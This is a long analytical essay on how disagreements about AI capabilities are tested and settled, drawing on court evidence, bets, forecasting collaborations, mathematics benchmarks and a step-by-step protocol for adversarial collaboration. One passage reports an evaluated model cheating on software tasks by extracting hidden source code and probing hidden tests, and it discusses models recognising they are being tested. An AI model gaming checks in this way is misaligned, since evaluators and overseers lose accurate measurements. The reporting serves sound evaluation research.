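The sample can't show that no user ever pasted in a caption. If one prompt in 100,000 were a copied caption, a sample of 10,000 prompts would contain none about nine times in ten. Yet users of DreamStudio, Stability's own website, had made 170 million images by October 2022, and at that rate about 1,700 of them would have come from captions. Getty lost on this point because it had to prove that users had pasted in captions and got watermarked images as a result, and it couldn't identify any user who had.

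For its own experiment, Stability took 1,000 random prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of real Stable Diffusion prompts. It made 4,000 images with each of four versions of the model and found no watermarks. Finding none with 1,000 prompts is still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%. That would be 6,000 images a day if users make two million a day, as estimated in an article in evidence. Both experts also thought the collection might over-represent artists, and Brox accepted that the experiment probably understated how common watermarks were. The judge gave the experiment very little weight.

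The judge accepted only two of Getty's phrases as realistic. One user had posted images on Reddit in August 2022 after asking for "vector art" and getting iStock watermarks. Another had made a picture of Donald Trump in jail with a prompt that ended in "news photo", but used a version of the model that was not part of the case. She concluded that people in the United Kingdom had probably received both the iStock and Getty Images watermarks from versions 1.2 to 1.4, and the Getty Images watermark from versions 2.0 and 2.1. She found no evidence that any ordinary user had received either watermark from the two later versions in the case.

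The judge later found that some of these watermarks infringed Getty's trade marks. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, she refused Stability permission to appeal against that finding but allowed Getty to appeal on a separate copyright claim. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal was to hear the appeal in 2026. The appeal concerns Stability's liability for copyright infringement, so the court has no obvious reason to revisit the judge's assessment of the prompts.

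### What staged prompts, logs and incidents can establish

Getty's case is useful because the court had all three kinds of evidence about one behaviour. The staged prompts showed that the older versions could produce watermarks and helped identify wording that triggered them. They also allowed a rough comparison between versions, since Farid saw fewer watermarks as he moved to newer ones. They could not establish that any customer had seen a watermark, because even a claim that something has happened once in ordinary use requires evidence about users as well as the model.

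Incidents provide evidence of how a system behaves in ordinary use. The posts on Reddit proved that watermarks appeared without anyone trying to produce them, and they included prompts that real people had written. They were little help in estimating frequency, because people post what surprises them. In an internal message in July 2022, before the model's release, one of Stability's engineers estimated that watermarks appeared in about one in every 20 to 25 architectural pictures. His estimate was more informative because he had at least some idea of how many pictures had no watermark.

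The absence of incidents is harder to interpret. Getty argued that users would throw away a spoiled image without telling anyone. The judge agreed that they often would, but was struck that people had complained publicly about the older versions and apparently never about the newer ones, even though Getty's staff and lawyers had searched for complaints. A lack of complaints is good evidence only where people would probably have complained about a problem. They are more likely to complain about a watermark across a picture than about a political slant they share.

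Of the three, only logs allow anyone to calculate a rate for ordinary use, and they are the hardest to get. Stability held more than 243 million images made by DreamStudio users. Its lawyers warned that transferring them would take 472 hours and that storing them would be very expensive, and Getty decided not to ask for them. The judge pointed out that Getty could have taken a sample. At the same speed, 10,000 images would have taken a little over a minute to transfer, and if one in 1,000 had a watermark, the sample would have included about ten watermarked images. The New York Times and its fellow plaintiffs, by contrast, spent months fighting for this kind of evidence.

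Even complete logs cover only a product's past users, filters and tasks, so they may be a poor guide to how an agent with new powers will behave. Someone deciding whether to give a model control of a company's email needs evidence before any blackmail attempt could appear in the logs, so a staged test is better evidence for that decision. Forecasting from the test's result still requires an estimate of how often the staged situation will arise.

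The judge's finding about "news photo" shows how weak pieces of evidence can support each other. Getty's experiment showed that the phrase could produce a watermark in the versions at issue, but a Getty witness had written the prompts. A real user had written such a prompt to make the picture of Trump, but with a different version. This evidence, together with the very large number of images people were making, persuaded the judge that someone in the United Kingdom had probably used the phrase with one of the versions at issue.

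## Whether tests agreed in advance have settled disputes about AI

Agreeing in advance on a test, or on what would count as evidence, has settled a few narrow disputes about AI but left the broad ones open. The judge in the Getty case could hold Getty to its sample because Getty had accepted the sampling method before anyone knew the result. Nobody enforces such agreements outside a courtroom, but some people who argue about AI have still made them.

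### Five pictures and $100

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, the blogger who retested GPT-3's failures that year, was trying out DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that makes pictures from written descriptions. It usually drew the things a prompt mentioned but often combined them wrongly. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, for example, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most such mistakes. A reader called Vitor thought they revealed a much deeper problem, the lack of an internal model of the world, and offered to bet on it.

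Alexander proposed the terms, which Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* sets out. On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image generator available, with Alexander deciding which that was:

- a stained-glass picture showing a raven with a key in its mouth, perched on the shoulder of a woman in a library
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
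- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D image of an astronaut in space who is holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

The generator would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, on at least three of the five prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. The loser would pay $100, and if the bettors disagreed about the result, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

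Because the test allowed ten attempts at each prompt, it measured capability more than reliability. A generator that gets 10% of its images right has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct image in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the prompts are equally hard, it has about a 77% chance of passing three or more of them, which was enough for Alexander to win.

In September 2022 he announced that he had already won because, by his count, Google's Imagen had passed three prompts. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. His 2022 post described this substitution as a demand that was not in the original bet, but Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, written in 2025, says the two of them had agreed to it.

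Readers objected that the pictures were wrong. Edwin Chen of Surge, a company that evaluates AI output, had his staff score them, and they accepted only the picture of the cat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe. The robot didn't look much like a farmer, and its basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait for the deadline.

| Date | Generator | Who scored it | Prompts passed |
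|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen (same pictures) | Surge | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

The terms required every detail to be right but didn't define how red a red basketball had to be. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post by an outsider who reran the prompts before the deadline, described the results as fairly convincing but raised the concern that Chen might reject the ball's colour. Gwern also had to judge the ball's colour in June 2025, and accepted it as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

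By then the colour of the ball could not change the result, because ChatGPT had passed two more prompts than Alexander needed. According to Astral Codex Ten, it passed all five on the first try. A generator that gets half of its images right would succeed on all five first tries only about 3% of the time.

The bet did not settle Vitor's claim about understanding. Alexander thinks that what people call understanding is matching sufficiently deep patterns, and someone who disagrees could accept all five pictures without changing their mind. Alexander also reported that ChatGPT failed a harder prompt, about a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. A reader of Marcus's newsletter had said in 2022 that the bet set a very low standard.

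The prompts had also been public for three years. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that examples are a poor test of general ability if developers know about them and can train on them. Alexander and Vitor could have guarded against this by asking Gwern to write five similar prompts and keep them secret until the deadline.

### A 20% risk or a 0.12% risk

In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of an adversarial collaboration it had organised among 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

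Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and the other two were experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

The participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics' median forecast was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate doesn't explain all of that fall, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

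Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the participants looked for cruxes, which are questions with an answer by about 2030 that would change both groups' forecasts. An invented example shows what an ideal crux would do. Suppose a worried person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and they consider some event that might happen by 2030:

| | Worried person | Sceptic |
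|---|---|---|
| Chance that the event happens | 50% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it happens | 40% | 30% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it doesn't | 10% | 0.4% |

Each person's figures are consistent with their present forecast (for the worried person, half of 40% plus half of 10% is 25%). The gap between them is now 24 points, and it will shrink to about 10 whether or not the event happens. It shrinks in both cases only because they disagree strongly about how likely the event is. If both gave it the same probability, they could not expect the result to bring them closer on average, as long as the worried person remained the more worried of the two.

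The participants found no question nearly as good. One of their best was whether ARC Evals (now METR) would find that AI systems had certain abilities to operate on their own, including resisting shutdown. The institute estimated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Even that question was ambiguous. One reader pointed out that resisting shutdown could mean renting computers from several cloud companies and running copies of itself there, or breaking into secure computing centres, which would be far harder.

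Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the gap remained, because the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well. They were also closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, with a median forecast of 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. A single result in 2030 is unlikely to overturn either starting point. For both groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds.

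The project therefore explained the disagreement without resolving it. Most of its questions will have answers in 2030, and the answers will show which group makes better short-range forecasts, although the institute asks how much that should affect trust in a forecast for 2100. The two groups may also disagree less in practice than their percentages imply, because some sceptics considered even a 1% risk high.

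### A search for near-term disagreement

Two well-known forecasts appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes how AI could begin to automate AI research and then become superhuman within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor, who had criticised the prime-number test of 2023, argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

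In July, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they didn't find any. Carlini then drafted a list of points on which they and the other three agreed. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Both sides expected AI systems to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, possibly including ARC-AGI-3. They also agreed that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They expected "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do at least as well as the best of them, to arrive in 2029 or later. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, which were two to four years later than the dates they had given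 in April.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness. This gave people who had thought such games were beyond AI reason to reconsider, but it did not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with *AI 2027*, because both sides had already allowed for such a result. They disagree about how much a benchmark score reveals about real work. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system could be superhuman on a test of software repairs and still be unable to replace software engineers, while *AI 2027* treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI could take over AI research.

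In the statement's one clear condition for defeat, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. That is a real concession, but it could take until 2035 to test. A reader asked which observations in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, but the statement doesn't identify any. Both sides wrote that they were still working together on measures that could distinguish the two futures early.

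One of their shared predictions may also be hard to score. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that by February 2026 a Google DeepMind agent called Aletheia had produced a mathematics paper without human intervention and solved four open problems on its own. The statement doesn't define new science precisely enough to settle whether a few theorems count, so someone could argue either that the prediction failed or that it still holds.

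### Ten problems with encrypted answers

In February 2026, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) set a test for AI systems that did not require the AI companies' consent. It consisted of ten problems that had come up in the mathematicians' own research. They had solved each one, with a proof of about five pages or less, but had not published the solutions. On 5 February they encrypted the solutions, posted them online and promised to reveal them on 13 February. This committed them to their answers before anyone submitted a proof, and kept the answers from people and AI systems in the meantime.

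The organisers left almost everything else open. Anyone could try the problems with any system. The organisers asked for full transcripts but did not require them, and they had no formal grading scheme. They said that ten questions were too few for a benchmark and that they hoped to learn how to design one.

Two of the ten answers were also less secret than intended. Martin Hairer, who set the first problem, had once posted a short sketch of the proof on his homepage, and GPT-5.2 Pro cited the sketch as though it were a detailed proof. Tamara Kolda set the tenth problem. An AI system improved on her solution, and she then found the system's main idea in an existing paper.

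OpenAI released its attempts at midnight at the end of 13 February. In OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026), the company said at least five were probably correct. It had also been confident about its answer to the second problem, but withdrew that claim after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* credits OpenAI with about five correct answers and Aletheia with six that most of its assessors accepted. In the organisers' own trials of publicly available models, the best answers to two of the ten problems were correct or essentially correct.

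People then argued about how much of the work the AI had done. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's models had worked with "expert feedback" from mathematicians, and that the rules did not allow human mathematical input. OpenAI described its supervision as limited and said it had sometimes suggested that a model retry a strategy that had looked promising. The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* called this strictly against the rules. The organisers had said they wanted to know what AI could do on its own, but they later acknowledged that they had not enforced any rules about how people used the problems. Some answers were also nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*.

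The first round therefore gave good evidence that AI could help prove new results, but much weaker evidence about what it could do alone.

### How First Proof changed its test

The organisers used these complaints to design the next round. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves on ten new problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. About 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and two or three experts read each answer. An expert had also checked each human solution before the test began. A similar check might have caught the impossible puzzles in Apple's study.

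| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Human help during the test | Not checked | None | None |
| Who judged the answers | Nobody formally | About 30 referees | About 30 referees |
| Best system's score out of 10 | About 6 | 6 or 7 | 9 |

Each problem's authors also wrote a statement in advance about its novelty and difficulty, which made it harder to reinterpret a success afterwards. Richard Schwartz, for example, had solved a problem about paper Möbius bands after about four years of work, and he set a variation on it. He wrote that a system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his published one was relevant and adapt it. He added that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his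 own. Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by adapting his proof. One followed his paper line by line in places, even using the same labels, without citing it.

The referees still passed that answer because its mathematics was correct, although they thought a journal would probably have rejected it at once for failing to credit Schwartz. Abouzaid and colleagues had told them not to fail a correct, comprehensible proof for bad writing or citations. Someone who wants to know whether a system can do a mathematician's job, and not only whether it can find a proof, may disagree with this rule.

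On seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave a passing answer. One system answered a question about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees, but none made substantial progress on a geometry problem that Larry Guth had solved in about two weeks of part-time work. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* presented the models as useful but deeply flawed assistants, and Nature reported that they had not matched the skills of top mathematicians. The scores alone don't establish either verdict. The organisers didn't give the ten problems to any mathematician with a 24-hour limit, and very few people could work in all the fields the problems covered.

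The scores also don't measure the share of research problems that AI can solve. The organisers tried the candidate problems on several models beforehand, and none of those models had solved any of the ten they kept. This adversarial filtering may have put Princeton's system at a disadvantage, because it was built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models used in the screening. The Princeton team also reported that timeouts had corrupted its run, so its poor results may partly reflect software faults.

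In October the organisers tested five systems on ten more problems. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil, a harness built by an academic team, had solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, each two more than in June, when OpenAI entered an older model. Each problem was solved by at least one system. Since the problems were new, part of the gain could be luck. If ProofCouncil had been equally likely to solve a problem in either round, its 16 successes across the two rounds would have included nine or more in October about 29% of the time. The October round allowed longer proofs, which makes real progress more plausible, though longer proofs aren't always harder.

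In October the organisers also began giving negative marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to decline problems they could not solve. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and solved three of the other five. An academic entry called MerLean solved four of the ten. A mathematician who has to check every answer might still prefer Siege.

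The only system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, solved none of the problems. First Proof concluded that open-weight systems were far behind. That conclusion is based on one model in one harness. The organisers plan to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* also describes a test of its own system on the October problems. The system didn't receive the answers, but they were already public. A language model graded its work by comparing its results with the published ones, without reviewing the proofs. A score obtained this way is much weaker evidence than one from the October round.

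*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), which cites First Proof as an independent assessment, shows why people can argue about AI and mathematics for so long. It states a deliberately loose conjecture, with eight uses of the word "some", that some AI tools will accomplish some research tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some human supervision, and so on. It says most of the public debate has been about which versions of this conjecture are true. First Proof replaced several of these "somes" with definite conditions. For example, ProofCouncil solved nine particular problems in October with no human help for $1,888. This makes it hard to maintain that AI can solve such problems only when a mathematician guides it, though people can still disagree about what the result means for mathematics.

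### Authors who judged an AI's version of their work

Experts usually agree on whether a mathematical proof is correct, which makes proofs a good subject for a test. They agree less often on whether open-ended research is good. Narayanan, Kapoor and 22 colleagues tried to test AI on such research in July 2026, in what they call "shadow evaluations".

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test based on two unpublished papers about AI. The researchers who wrote those papers wrote down their main research questions. AI agents then got the questions, six days, and thousands of dollars to spend on computing and on calls to AI models. The original researchers reviewed the two papers that the agents produced and clearly rejected both.

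Like First Proof, this design uses questions whose answers the agents can't look up. The judges had also spent months on the same question. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the agents'. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge both problems, but they chose not to use anonymous peer review because they think reviewers in AI are often careless or assigned to papers outside their expertise.

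First Proof's referees also knew they were reading AI work, since the organisers hid only which system had written it. This guarded against bias in comparisons between systems, but bias against AI could still affect comparisons with people. That risk is smaller for proofs than for research papers, because a referee who dislikes AI still has to find an error in a proof, while a judgement that a paper is unambitious is much harder to check.

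Two rejections are also weak evidence of how often an agent can write a good enough paper. If an agent's papers were good enough 75% of the time, two out of two would still fail about 6% of the time. The researchers' reading of the agents' logs, which took over 100 hours, is more persuasive. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. They spent less than half of their budget for calls to AI models, although the researchers had encouraged them to use all of it. They also broke explicit limits on the length of the paper. Verifying these failures doesn't require sharing the reviewers' taste. But as a reader pointed out, the harness, which is the software around the model, could still be at fault, because planning, budgeting and deciding when to stop may depend on it as much as on the model.

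Rapid automation of AI research would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's public view of AI as a normal technology. They disclosed this, recruited colleagues who did not all share that view, and reported where the team disagreed. Some members thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought the agents had become stuck on early ideas and could not use criticism. But the *AI 2027* authors had not agreed in advance that two such papers would be a fair test, so they have no obligation to change their forecasts in response to the result. Narayanan and Kapoor would like to include "adversarial collaborators" in later rounds.

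### Which disputes closed

The argument over the five prompts ended when someone other than Alexander judged the pictures and the result was no longer close. The agreed terms helped by setting a date and a winning score and naming a judge, but most of them were already in place in September 2022, when Alexander scored the pictures himself and the argument got worse.

First Proof settled the question of human help even though the companies did not have an equal say in its design. Its organisers took control of the runs and published the answers, the referees' reports and the logs. AI companies and their critics already accepted expert review as the way to judge a proof, so they didn't have to negotiate a standard first. The shadow evaluations had no shared standard, so an opponent's agreement beforehand would have mattered more there.

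The forecasters had the most thorough discussion and changed their views the least. Their question was about 2100, and nothing they could observe by 2030 was closely enough connected to it. The two rival forecasts presented a different obstacle, because they differed little about the next few years. In both cases the opponents were willing to accept a test but could not find one that would settle the matter soon. The consciousness researchers had at least found predictions on which their theories differed.

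In these five cases, no opponents in a dispute about a language model's abilities designed a test together, had it run and published the result jointly. Alexander and Vitor came closest, but their dispute was about an image generator, and Alexander wrote all five prompts. Tests agreed in advance probably succeed less often than these cases suggest, because abandoned bets and collaborations, like those missing from the survey of participants, seldom leave a record.

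## How to run an adversarial collaboration on a claim about an AI system

The bettors, forecasters and mathematicians who agreed on tests of AI in advance left no protocol for two people who disagree about a language model. Those two people would have to assemble one from the psychologists' rules, advice from people who have followed those rules, and lessons from mistakes in earlier disputes about AI. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* (2026) recommends the method when people accuse each other of using biased methods or disagree about how to measure something, and disputes about AI tests usually involve both.

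The nine steps below use an invented dispute, with invented numbers, as an example. A critic says that a language model can't reason, because irrelevant details in a question lead it to wrong answers. A defender says that it reasons well enough for school mathematics. Each has published examples that the other considers unfair.

### 1. Agree on the wording of the claim

Each side writes out the other's position and revises it until the other side accepts it as fair. The Adversarial Collaboration Project, which Clark and Tetlock founded, asks all its participants to do this.

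Opponents who do this often discover that they have been using the same word in different senses. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (Blohm, Peters and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of 15 teams of opponents that a neuroscience conference brought together. Some teams found that their controversy had mostly been about vocabulary, and it largely disappeared. Others had to break a word such as "generalization" into narrower terms that they could measure, which sometimes resolved part of the disagreement and otherwise made it easier to discuss.

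The critic and the defender have the same trouble with the word "reason", so they replace it with a sentence whose wording both accept: "On arithmetic word problems that most adults can solve and that contain one irrelevant detail, this version of the model gives the right final answer X% of the time." They disagree only about X. They define an irrelevant detail as a sentence that a reader could delete without changing the answer. The problems must be in English, take two to four steps and have a whole number as the answer.

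The critic agrees to stop arguing about reasoning during the test, and the defender agrees not to rely on the model's high average on ordinary school problems. In return, neither can easily say afterwards that the test was about something else.

### 2. Write down the predictions and what each result would mean

The critic predicts at most 60% and the defender at least 85%. They agree that a result in between supports neither. Each side will write 100 test cases, and they will report the two sets separately, because an average of all 200 would depend on the arbitrary choice to take half from each side.

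They also write down what they will conclude from each possible result:

| Result | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|
| At most 60% on both sets | The critic's prediction was right, and the defender will say so publicly |
| At least 85% on both sets | The defender's prediction was right, and the critic will say so publicly |
| Anything else, with the sets less than 15 points apart | The result supports neither side |
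| Anything else, with the sets 15 or more points apart | Neither prediction holds for such problems in general, and the two sides will look for what makes the sets different |

People can easily explain away an unwelcome result, so the collaborators have to write the table before the test. A participant in the survey by Isch and colleagues advised writing down "conditional beliefs" as well as predictions. The critic might write, for example, that a score of 90% would show that irrelevant details are harmless in short problems but not in long ones. If the critic makes that argument after the test, readers can see that the critic didn't invent it to explain away the score.

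They then check that 100 cases per side are enough. If the model's true accuracy is p and the n cases are independent, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 cases, that is 4.9 points if p is 60% and 3.6 points if p is 85%. The predictions are 25 points apart, so a model with a true accuracy of 85% would almost never score 60% or less.

However, a model whose true accuracy is exactly 60% would score above 60% nearly half the time, and the critic's prediction would then fail by chance. A stricter rule could require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie on the predicted side of the line. On a set of 100, the critic would then need a score of 50 or less, and the defender 92 or more. They choose the simpler rule and agree to print the interval beside each score.

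### 3. Choose an arbiter

The arbiter in the example is a statistician with no ties to the company that made the model. She holds the test cases and runs the test.

One arbiter who answered Isch and colleagues didn't let herself know which condition was which until she had analysed the data and written up the results. Some arbiters negotiated with each side in separate email threads when tempers rose. Participants also recommended a written agreement, "almost as a contract". The statistician copies these ideas. An assistant labels the two sets of cases X and Y, and she will not learn who wrote which set until she has scored the answers.

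The agreement should also say who pays for the tests. Running a few hundred word problems costs very little, but tests of AI agents can cost thousands of dollars, and the developer may be the only party willing to pay. Splitting the cost or finding an outside funder is safer. If the developer pays, it should pay in full before anyone sees a result.

### 4. Build and vet the cases

Each side writes 100 problems for the test and 20 for a pilot. Both sides contribute because neither would trust a set written entirely by the other, and because the difference between the two sets may be informative. They write new problems instead of copying them from textbooks, which may be in the model's training data.

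Each problem has a twin that leaves out the irrelevant detail but is otherwise identical. If the model gets 62% of the problems right but 95% of their twins, the details are causing most of the errors. If it gets only 64% of the twins right, the problems are too hard for it even without the details, and the critic's explanation is wrong even though the score is low.

Either side may challenge a case because it breaks the agreed definition, has a wrong answer in the key or has more than one reasonable answer, but not because it is difficult. Suppose the critic submits this problem: "A baker makes 48 rolls and sells 31. Seven of the rolls are burnt. How many are left to sell?" The critic's answer is 17. The defender objects that a baker might not sell burnt rolls, which would make 10 a sensible answer. The arbiter agrees, and the critic changes "are burnt" to "have seeds on top".

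Five adults then solve each problem, and a problem stays in the test only if at least four of them give the answer in the key. Their answers also provide a human score, which will be useful if the model does badly and someone claims people would do no better.

Neither side may try its candidate problems on the model, since the critic could then keep only the problems it fails and the defender only those it solves. The arbiter can't enforce this rule if the model is public, but she can ask each side to write 20 of its 100 problems in a supervised session without access to the model, then compare the scores on those 20 with the scores on the other 80. With so few problems, only a difference of about 25 percentage points would stand out from chance, so the comparison would catch only heavy filtering.

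The challenges also create a risk that the cases will leak to the developer, because each side has to see the other's cases and the defender may have friends at the company. The best protection is to test a version of the model that the developer finalized before anyone wrote the problems, since it can't have been trained on them. The arbiter also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole set, a short code that would change if anyone altered a problem. This commits both sides to the cases without revealing them, much as the encrypted solutions did in First Proof. Later versions of the model may be trained on the problems once they are public, so a follow-up test will need new ones.

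### 5. Fix the conditions and the scoring

The plan names the exact model version, the harness, the tools, the reply length limit and the randomness setting. It also sets an elicitation budget, under which the defender may try up to ten prompts on the pilot problems and must then choose one for the test. The critic accepts this because a defender who chose the prompt can't blame it for a failure. If the claim were about what ordinary users experience, the test would use a plain prompt instead.

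They argue about one of the defender's prompts, which tells the model to ignore irrelevant information. The defender calls this elicitation, but the critic says it gives away the point of the test. They forbid it because the agreed claim is about whether the model identifies irrelevant information without being told to. Other opponents could reasonably allow it, as long as they decided before the test.

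The scoring rule can matter more than any of these conditions. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that June and tried to estimate its 50% time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains, this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It isn't how long the model can run. The evaluators caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model they had tested on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. The estimate depended on how they treated such attempts:

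| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite would take a person 16 hours or more, so the 270-hour estimate is based on very little data. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

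Each treatment has a different flaw. Counting cheating as failure is right for a claim about doing tasks as instructed, but it understates the ability of a model that cheated on a task it could have done honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for beating the checker. Leaving out attempts with cheating assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, and it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

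METR knew which estimate to put first because it had a standard method in advance, but the method couldn't make that estimate reliable. Opponents can do a little better by also agreeing on what counts as cheating, who applies that definition, and whether to close a loophole and rerun the task. They need to agree on the wording of the tasks at the same time, because METR believes that prompts and instructions affect how often a model cheats.

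Some replies to word problems will be hard to score. The model may give two answers, ask what the question means or run out of space. The critic and the defender agree to count all of these as wrong, and to report how the scores would change if they were counted as right, so that readers can see whether the verdict depends on them. Three such replies on the critic's set could raise a score from 62% to 65%, which would not affect the verdict.

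A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and METR noticed Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. This probably matters little for word problems, which look like a test no matter who sends them, but it could decide the result if the claim were about honesty or obedience. For claims of that kind, the two sides should hide the cases among ordinary requests, agree on what counts as a sign of recognition, and report the results with and without the cases that show one. Looking for these signs usually requires the model's raw reasoning, which OpenAI gave METR but the public may not be able to see. Even with the raw reasoning, the two sides may miss some cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

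### 6. Pilot on cases that nobody will count

The 40 pilot problems are for finding faults in the test. The scoring program may reject "17 rolls" because it expects "17", or the length limit may cut off correct answers from models that write a lot of working. A pilot would probably have exposed the fault in the 2023 programming test, in which extra formatting made correct code fail. The defender also uses the pilot problems to choose a prompt.

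Both sides hand in their 200 main problems before the pilot starts, so that they can't use the pilot to learn which kinds of problem the model fails and then write more or fewer of them. They discard the pilot results because the defender has chosen a prompt that suits the pilot problems, so the score on them would be too high.

If the pilot shows that both predictions are badly wrong, the two sides can revise them, provided they also publish the originals. If the revised predictions are the same, the two sides don't need to run the test.

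### 7. Lock the plan

The arbiter preregisters the claim, the predictions, the table of meanings, the conditions, the scoring program and the fingerprint of the cases. After that, only she can approve a change, and only to repair a fault that stops the test from running.

It helps to show outsiders the plan while there is still time to change it. The conference that brought together the 15 teams posted each proposal for open comment. Blohm and colleagues note that researchers often present nearly finished work and hear a question that would have been useful six months earlier. The two sides can also submit the plan to a journal as a registered report, which the journal accepts or rejects on its methods before anyone collects data. Isch and colleagues recommend this because jointly designed tests tend to produce complicated results, and reviewers may prefer dramatic ones.

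The plan also has to cover what happens if the developer changes or withdraws the model. The critic and the defender agree that the test will count if the model has already answered at least 150 of the 200 problems, along with their twins. If the change or withdrawal comes sooner, they will publish what they have as incomplete and start again with another model. They would need new predictions, because the defender may expect a newer model to do better. They will not combine answers from two versions into one score.

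### 8. Run the test

The arbiter sends both sides' problems in one random order, keeping each problem next to its twin. If the model changes halfway through, the change will then affect both sides' cases about equally, and if the test stops early, the answers will still come from a random sample of the problems. She starts a fresh conversation for each problem so that none can affect the answer to another. She saves every reply with its date in case nobody can repeat the test later. With an open-weight model, she could simply keep a copy of the model.

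Each problem gets one attempt, and the first complete run counts. The plan has to include this rule because the model's answers are partly random. If p(1 − p) averages 0.12 across problems, as in the earlier example of a model tested on many items, the difference between two runs on the same 100 problems has a standard deviation of about five points. A critic who saw 62% could rerun the test a few times and quite possibly get 59%.

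### What 62% and 91% would mean

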